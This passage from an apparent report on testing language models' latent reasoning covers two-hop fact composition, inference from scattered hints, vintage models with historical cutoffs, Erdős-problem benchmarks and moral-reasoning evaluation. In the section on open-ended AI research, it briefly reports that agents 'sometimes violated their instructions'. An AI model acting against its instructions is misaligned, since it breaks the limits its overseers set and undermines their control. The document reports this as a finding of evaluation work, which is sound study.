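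Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to get Llama to combine the facts. A forward pass runs through the layers in order, so the model must retrieve the marriage fact in a lower layer than the birthplace fact. If models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been near 50%. The researchers forced this order by training the marriage facts into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay in its tenth layer when it read about Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this on the training questions, but not on the held-out ones.

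### Where composition succeeds

Balesni and colleagues also found three settings in which models answered above chance without written steps. In one, the marriage and the birthplace always appeared together in a training document. This may not be synthesis because, as they point out, training on such a document can teach the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", so it may never need Hay. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, and with ten couples it returned to chance, although the loss remained better than chance.

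In another setting, Llama was not fine-tuned, and the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other triplets. The model could read both facts as it answered, so it didn't have to retrieve them from its parameters.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no model reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter models with the standard transformer design reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

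The third setting gives the best evidence. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama one invented fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on it having learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. Because she is invented, no training document could have connected her to Odersky. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

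The researchers say that shortcuts cannot explain this result. That claim may be slightly too strong. In one of their examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess facts about Finland from her name alone. The questions about programming languages don't have this weakness, and I see nothing in a name that would point to Scala.

### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

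Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal form that produces the word may be useless for looking up a birthplace. Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model outputs "Hay" and then reads it as input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the problem in a small eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 38,000 of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only as individual facts.

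On new two-hop questions, the model did well if the second step used one of the 38,000 facts it had practised combining. If the second step used one of the 2,000 facts it had not practised combining, the model stayed near chance however long it trained. Whether it had practised combining the fact in the first step mattered much less.

The researchers traced the failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they were never trained to do for the 2,000 facts. Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of a bridge entity with one from a different question about the same entity, the model could still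 reach the right answer, so the first step was working. When they trained the upper layers to look up the 2,000 facts from internal representations, accuracy rose substantially.

A looped model sends its internal results through the same layers a second time, so the layers that look up the first fact can look up the second one too. On questions whose second fact the model had only seen alone, looping raised accuracy to 97% when the first fact was one of the 38,000 and to 84% when it was not. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

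However, looped models do not always learn to combine separately learned facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies of this kind train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In their tests, existing looped models almost always failed on questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. Their new looped models pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer. When they were trained to predict every token, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they still recalled both facts.

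These findings fit the experiments with Russ and Scala fairly well. Hay's birthplace was never the second step of a training question, while people have probably written many sentences that depend on knowing who created Scala. But the small models were trained on strings of symbols rather than ordinary prose, and Balesni and colleagues say they do not know why one natural fact makes such a difference.

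### Measuring composition

A raw score on two-hop questions mixes ignorance with failure to combine. A model that doesn't know who Russ married will get the question wrong however well it reasons. A better measure counts only the questions for which the model knows both facts:

C = P(combined answer right, given both facts known)

Suppose a model knows both facts behind 800 combined questions and answers 280 of them correctly. Then C = 280/800 = 0.35. The remaining 0.65 is the compositionality gap, as Press and colleagues (2023) define it.

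Some of the 280 correct answers may come from shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues checked for these when they tested 19 models on questions about real people, places and organisations. One question was who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. To check for a shortcut, an examiner can ask only who founded the record label, or only who founded The Centurians. If the model still gives the expected name, it doesn't need both steps, so the researchers excluded such questions.

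Suppose this check finds a shortcut rate *s* of 0.05, which is 40 of the 800 questions. Removing them leaves 240 correct answers out of 760. The general formula gives the same result:

(C − s) / (1 − s) = (0.35 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.32

With 800 questions, the sampling error on C is about 0.03 in either direction, roughly as large as this correction, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. The models may also know different facts, in which case their values of C are calculated from different sets of questions. An examiner can avoid this second problem by comparing the models only on questions for which both know both facts.

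The corrected value can still be too high. If a single sentence on a web page gives the founder of The Centurians' label, a model may have memorised the answer to the full question and still fail both shortened versions. Balesni and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat their results on real facts as proof of reasoning.

### Natural facts that nobody combines

Ryan Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reduces this risk by combining unrelated facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-step question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

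Greenblatt limited guessing and shortcuts in several ways:

- Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. The intermediate values vary in the same way.
- He left out steps so familiar that they hardly count as steps. "The 17th US president" appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model may treat them as the same thing.
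- No question uses the same type of step twice, which rules out asking for the element that has the atomic number of oxygen.

He also checked that the questions were answerable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

The table gives the percentage of questions that two of the models answered correctly when they had to answer immediately. "Filler" means that Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

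| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two steps and 3.9% on three. Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four steps. Guessing cannot account for Gemini's results, because even with a shortcut rate of 5%, and assuming Gemini knows the single facts, the corrected value for two steps with filler is about 0.58.

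A model runs its layers on every token it reads, so 300 tokens of filler give it more computation before it has to answer, even though the filler contains no information about radon or Nebraska. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

Greenblatt warns that Gemini 3 Pro may have done reasoning that he couldn't see. Google provides no way to turn the model's reasoning off, so he wrote the start of its reply and marked the answer wrong if any reasoning came back. But the service he used could have failed to return some of the reasoning. He puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's poor results on four-step questions are evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have helped there too. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, and a much higher limit made little difference.

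In a related test, Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum, its score fell to 7.3%, while Gemini's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. Using one result to find the next seems to be much harder than recalling several facts.

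Results also depend on which facts are used. With better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of four-step questions. It only had to match entries between tables, but it did so far more reliably than the 8-billion-parameter models handled birth years.

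In informal tests on 24 handwritten questions, GPT-6 Astra answered some four- or five-step questions without writing out the steps, though not reliably, and often succeeded where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Before Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributed most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a forward pass. Examiners should therefore report scores with and without written steps separately, since a model can improve greatly on one and little on the other.

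### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues conclude from their mixed results that a model can answer correctly from memory or by a shortcut (a spurious success), or answer wrongly because the test conditions keep it from using an ability it has (a spurious failure). If they had stopped after the experiment with Russ and Hay, they might have inferred that language models cannot combine facts silently. Testing only real facts might have led them to credit models with reasoning that was partly memory.

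| Possible error | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious success | The model memorised the combined answer | Invent at least one of the facts |
| Spurious success | Part of the question is enough | Ask the question with a step missing |
| Spurious success | One answer is usually right | Use questions with many possible answers |
| Spurious failure | The model doesn't know one of the facts | Ask about each fact separately |
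| Spurious failure | The model misunderstands the question | Let it write out its steps |
| Spurious failure | Fine-tuning taught the facts in an unusable form | Combine an invented fact with a natural one |
| Spurious failure | The model has too little computation | Add filler or repeat the question |

Inventing both facts rules out memorised answers, but a model may then fail because the training conditions are unlike pretraining, not because it can't combine facts. In pretraining, a model meets an entity in many different contexts, whereas each bridge entity in the main experiment had only two single facts and one two-hop question. Combining an invented fact with a natural one avoids much of this problem, so Llama's 20% on such pairs is more informative than its failure on fully invented facts.

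A score well above chance shows that a model can combine facts in at least some cases, provided the examiner has ruled out memory and shortcuts. A score at chance shows only that the model did not combine them under the conditions tested.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In inductive synthesis, a model has to infer a key fact from many hints, none of which is enough alone, because the training text never states the fact. This differs from a two-hop question, where each fact is stated somewhere and the model has to connect them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested inductive synthesis with five tasks, in which models had to infer the identity of a city, the bias of a coin, a mathematical function, a mixture of two functions, and the values of hidden variables.

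For the city task, the researchers gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and others identified by their real names. One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which generally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. The model also has to know where Sydney and the other named cities are.

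To avoid placing a hidden city close to a named one, the researchers used only named cities at least 2,000 km away. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures from pretraining. They fine-tuned ten copies of the model, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each hidden city. No example asked for a hidden city's name or gave any information about it other than its location.

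*Connecting the Dots* reports that the models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the question and no written steps allowed. The models could also use the city they had inferred to identify its country's food. When asked which food people commonly eat in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

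To rule out a general habit of answering "Paris", the researchers measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about a different code name. The models did consistently better than this baseline. The researchers also put up to 200 training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, and that model essentially failed. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling individual distances when asked.

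However, all five hidden cities are among the most famous in their regions, so a model that had inferred only "somewhere in western Europe" might well have said "Paris". The models also did well on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included other cities in the same country, but they could have done so by favouring the most famous option. Less famous cities such as Lyon or Osaka would better test how precisely a model can locate a city.

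The coin task doesn't have this problem. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and each training example showed the model only a small part of that evidence. The models' absolute accuracy was low, but those trained on the 80% coin gave that figure a higher probability than the others did. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

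GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. But results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, and GPT-3.5 failed to describe some of the more complicated functions. The researchers also built each training set around the facts they wanted the model to infer, whereas in ordinary training text the same hints would be scattered among much irrelevant material.

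Later work has extended the finding to other kinds of hidden fact. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which models described a behaviour they had learned through fine-tuning, although no training example described it. It also reports a different kind of inference, where models use facts stated in earlier training to explain later examples. For example, a model might read that one fictional chatbot always answers in German, then train on German replies from an unnamed chatbot and infer that they come from the chatbot it read about.

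## Synthesis that goes beyond the training text

A model that names a hidden city infers something its training text never states, but the researchers already knew the answer and had planted the clues. In a stronger kind of synthesis, the model reaches a conclusion that nobody had written down by its training cutoff.

Statements that nobody has written down are easy to find. Before Greenblatt, probably no one had written that radon's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, because no one had a reason to. An unwritten conclusion is more impressive if specialists had looked for it and failed, and it also has to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data. Many false statements are absent too. The paper places discoveries on a "frontier" of conjectures, which the data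 make more plausible than noise but don't confirm or rule out. A model that produces conjectures of this kind will probably produce errors along with any discoveries, so someone has to tell them apart.

An examiner can train a vintage model, one that has seen only text from before a cutoff date, and ask it for something people discovered later. Marking is easy because the answer is now known, but the examiner has to keep decades of later writing out of the training text. Alternatively, the examiner can give a current model an open problem. The answer can't leak into the training text because no one has it yet, but someone has to check whatever the model produces.

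### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest vintage model they know of, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from their training data.

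talkie did about as well as its twin on basic tests of language and arithmetic. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930. An invented example shows why. Suppose a test has 400 questions with four options each, and 100 of them concern later developments. The twin gets 60% of both kinds right. talkie gets 53% of the older questions right and has to guess on the later ones, which gives it 25%. Its total is 159 + 25 = 184, or 46%, so it trails by 14 points. On the 300 older questions alone, it trails by 7. The anachronistic questions penalise talkie for its cutoff, not for how well it learned. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

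The researchers also measured talkie's surprise at later history, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". A text takes more bits to encode if the model gives it a lower probability, and dividing the bits by the text's length in bytes makes texts of different lengths comparable. If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2<sup>−120</sup>, for example, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a useful sign that the cutoff worked, but it is weak evidence about synthesis, because the word "transistor" would get a low probability whether or not talkie could have predicted the event.

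Its attempts at programming come closer to a depth probe, since Python did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They put a few random Python functions in the prompt as examples, allowed 100 attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small edits of the examples.

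In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that makes 100 slightly altered copies could also produce the minus sign by chance. An examiner could check by comparing how often the minus sign appears in this task and in tasks that don't call for an inverse.

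### Leaks and garbled text

Levine and colleagues' own results show how hard it is to keep vintage models free of contamination, though they describe such models as "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The researchers attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. They also report that the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

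A program had filtered the training text for anachronistic strings of words. Later material can still get in when a library misdates a modern book, or when an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. Even a small amount of later material matters for a depth probe if it contains the answer.

Outsiders can't easily search for such leaks. In May 2026, the talkie page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered the base model, the chat version and the modern twin, but not the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post with the same title as the report, Willison (2026) quotes Levine as saying the team will do its best to share the data, or at least the scripts that reproduce it.

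Modern models also helped to train the chat version. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred, which raised the average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers accept that this makes its behaviour less true to the period, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after training. An examiner can avoid the problem by testing the base model, but must then rewrite each question as a passage for it to complete.

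A vintage model may fail to make a discovery because of errors in its training text, which makes its failures hard to interpret. All the text came from paper, and older scanning software garbles many words. In controlled experiments, models trained on this software's output achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, for the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts.

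### Later vintage models

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the text. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they accepted an answer only if its words came from an old source passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Modern influence was smaller but still present, because Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples and other models helped select the data as judges.

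Luo and colleagues also measured surprise, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Vintage models showed higher surprise for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed about the same surprise throughout. This makes it unlikely that the recent descriptions were simply harder for any model to predict.

They also gave several models two sets of multiple-choice questions on school science, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which are unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Guessing would score about 25%.

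| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions may be anachronistic, which would lower the vintage models' scores. Even so, a model that barely beats guessing on the harder questions is unlikely to make scientific discoveries.

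Other vintage models appeared in October 2026. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for Classical Chinese. *Wieszcz-XIX* also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Such a family would be useful to an examiner because, if only the versions with later cutoffs can answer a question, the answer probably came from text that the earlier versions lacked.

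### General relativity from a 1911 cutoff

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test for a vintage model. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that succeeded would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

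General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Its central equation is

R<sub>ik</sub> − ½ g<sub>ik</sub>R = −κT<sub>ik</sub>

where the left side describes the curvature and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

By the end of 1911, Einstein had published part of general relativity. He had argued in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, and in 1911 he had used this idea to calculate how far the Sun should bend starlight. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes the remaining work. In 1912 Einstein realised he needed the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. They came close to the right equation but dropped it because they wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein reached the final version in November 1915.

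Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but calls such models "structurally incapable" of inventing those assumptions. He argues that the measurements didn't require a new theory. Newton's law was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly, a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, seemed to be caused by an undiscovered planet. A system that looked only for the simplest summary of the data would have kept Newton's theory and added the planet.

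This is a good argument about a system that learns from astronomical measurements. A language model is also trained on what physicists wrote about the flaws they saw in their theories, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could detect the conflict between Newton's absolute time and Maxwell's account of light. No one yet knows whether such a model could then find the remedy. Hassabis's cutoff also leaves the first step of the remedy in the training text, so a test of Zahavy's claim should use a cutoff before 1907.

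Copying would be fairly easy to detect from the model's numbers. Einstein's 1911 paper predicted only half the bending of starlight that general relativity gives, so a model that relied on it would give the wrong figure. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains that general relativity also accounts for the extra shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, without any adjustment.

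A model that passed would have reached a conclusion absent from its training text, provided nothing had leaked and the prompt had not hinted at it. A question such as "Could gravity be a curvature of space and time?" would supply most of the answer. The model would also have to commit to one theory. If it proposed a thousand, the examiner, who knows which one survived, would make the hardest choice for it.

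Passing the test would not show that the model could find such a problem on its own, as Einstein did when observations gave him little reason to look. One success would also be weak evidence for the general ability that Hassabis infers from it. Failure would currently show even less, because the vintage models do poorly in school science.

It would be easier to take a modern model and disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with a 20-billion-parameter model. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations had reinterpreted the evidence in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the names were left in, but in only 48%, about chance, when every name was replaced. The exception was special relativity, where it scored 100% in both versions because the expression (1 − v²)<sup>−1/2</sup>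 identifies the theory even when the symbols are renamed. The 60 trials were 12 repeats of five episodes, so the averages may not hold for others. But the relativity result shows that a disguise can fail completely on the kind of discovery an examiner would most like to use.

### Open problems in mathematics

Companies have announced several AI solutions to open problems, but usually without saying how many problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) try to measure success under fixed conditions. Their test, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems. He required each to be important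 enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved five problems at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

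One of the three extra solutions settled a question from 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Doubling repeatedly from 1 gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 0.5 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and the best known construction had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small for large enough sets. The solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the official score.

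A model can't copy a complete solution that doesn't exist, but a problem listed as open may have a solution that the list's keeper doesn't know about. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom objected that the model had found solutions in the literature that he hadn't known about. The problems in the new test have attracted much more attention, so an overlooked solution is less likely. Astra's repeated successes are also evidence against a single hidden source, because on a first reading its six solutions to one problem used three distinct arguments, and its four solutions to another also used three.

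A new proof need not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to a known method, one that everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination as a spectrum that runs from reproducing a solution in the literature towards recombining known results in ways that can amount to real research. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the literature. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Recombining known techniques is still synthesis, and its depth depends on how hard the combination was to find. Mathematicians will need time to judge that for Astra's proofs.

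A model that fails this test may be more capable than its result suggests. It may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a result that mathematicians take for granted. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

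Open problems also become less useful as tests once they are solved, because later models may learn the solutions in training. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned these solutions in pretraining. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the problems solved before the models' cutoffs and compare scores on the rest.

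### Research questions without a proof checker

In most research, no program can check the answer, and the researcher has to decide which experiments to run and what they show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work with two questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not recall the answers or find them on the web. The questions were not open in the way that Erdős's are, though, because the human authors had already worked on them.

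Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed and rejected both papers. The researchers repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. They also read the full records of the agents' work and found that agents sometimes violated their instructions.

The original authors know the subject unusually well, but they may prefer work like their own. Reviewers at NeurIPS also reject about three-quarters of human submissions, so two rejections do not show that the agents are far worse than human researchers. The study does show that an agent can do all the technical work on a research question and still fail to convince an expert.

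### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If Claude worked out the system from published biology alone, this was the stronger kind of synthesis. But the group's findings could have been in the material Claude was given or in the training text of a later version. A scientist who had heard about the work could also have steered Claude towards it. Any of these could have led to the same announcement.

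The group's account does not prove that Claude used its findings. A conversation does not change a model's parameters, so Claude cannot use information from one chat in another unless the developer later trains on the first chat or the system carries notes between them.

Even a small chance of a leak can undermine a claim like this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the findings reached Claude. With them, it would describe the system correctly 90% of the time, and without them only 1% of the time, because the discovery is hard. The probability of a correct answer with a leak is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and without a leak it is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. A correct answer is then ten times as likely to have come with a leak as without one. These figures are invented, but the less likely a model is to find something unaided, the more a small chance of a leak matters, so impressive discoveries need especially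 good evidence of where the answer came from. The same reasoning would apply to a vintage model that produced general relativity.

Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the prompts, the dates of the group's conversations and whether it had trained on those conversations. It could also give the same prompts and published data to a version of Claude whose training ended before the group first shared anything. If that version also found the enzyme system, it could not have learned about it from the group's conversations.

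## Moral reasoning as distinct from moral verdicts

A correct description of how an unknown enzyme system works is unlikely to be a lucky guess, but a correct moral verdict easily could be. If the only possible answers are "right" and "wrong", random guessing will get about half of them correct, and a model has also been trained on many people's opinions about which acts are wrong. An examiner using a moral question as a depth probe therefore has to assess the reasoning behind the verdict.

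### Agreement, defensibility and reasons

Tom, who is very short-sighted, drives a school bus. He tells his sister Mara in confidence that he has stopped wearing his glasses at work, and he refuses to tell his employer. Should Mara tell the employer?

Suppose a model answers yes. Its verdict may match common opinion, meaning that most people would also say yes. The verdict may be defensible, meaning that a reasonable person could support it with good arguments. The model may also have reached it for a relevant reason, that Tom could fail to see a cyclist or a red light. A score based only on the word "yes" doesn't show which of these are true.

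A model can agree with people's moral verdicts and still be wrong or reason badly. Around 1700, few people in Britain objected to the slave trade, so a model that matched their opinion would have been badly wrong. A model can also reach a defensible verdict for a poor reason, for example by telling Mara to report Tom because the company might reward her. Kilov and colleagues compare tests of agreement to an arithmetic test that marks a system on how well it predicts people's answers. Such a system could score perfectly by repeating common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

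*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models matched human judgments where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models failed to reproduce the range of views and relied on a narrower set of values. A test with many dilemmas that people agree on will therefore make a model look closer to human opinion than a test with many that divide them.

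Most tests still measure agreement. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested verdicts. The table shows how many also tested other things.

| What the papers tested | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether verdicts match a reference, such as crowd workers' answers | 52 | 75% |
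| Whether verdicts are consistent across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| How good the model's reasoning is | 27 | 39% |
| Whether the model can weigh the relevant features of a case | 23 | 33% |
| Whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range | 10 | 15% |
| Whether the model can tell that it needs more information | 3 | 4% |
| Whether the model's stated reasons actually led to its verdict | 0 | 0% |

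The zero in the last row matters most for a depth probe. A model can attach a good justification to a verdict it reached in some other way, and none of these papers checked for that.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a roadmap for better tests in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes the roadmap with comments from Joshua May, a philosopher at the university who co-wrote it. The roadmap relies on the distinction between moral performance, which requires only acceptable answers, and moral competence, which also requires the right reasons.

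The two terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. With people, we often infer competence from performance. Someone who speaks fluent Finnish on any topic almost certainly knows Finnish, because nobody could memorise enough sentences to fake it. A language model has stored far more text than any person, so its good moral answers are much weaker evidence of moral competence. This is the facsimile problem, seen earlier in the model that recited a textbook on rescue at sea.

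The roadmap recommends adversarial questions, which are designed to make an imitator fail. The questions should be new to the model, and the answer the questioner seems to want should be wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and unusually complicated family relationships. A model that matches patterns might respond with stock arguments about incest, which would miss the point if no relatives had slept together.

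Small changes to a question can also reveal that a model's moral answers are unstable. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same moral questions, depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or choose from a list. They recommend putting each scenario to a model in several wordings and formats.

An adversarial test can show that a model is imitating, but passing it is only indirect evidence of competence. For confirmatory evidence, an examiner can check that the model's answers change when they should. This is difficult because a verdict can depend on many interacting considerations, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie conceals a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The group therefore recommends building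 questions with many replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not, and seeing which ones affect the model's answers.

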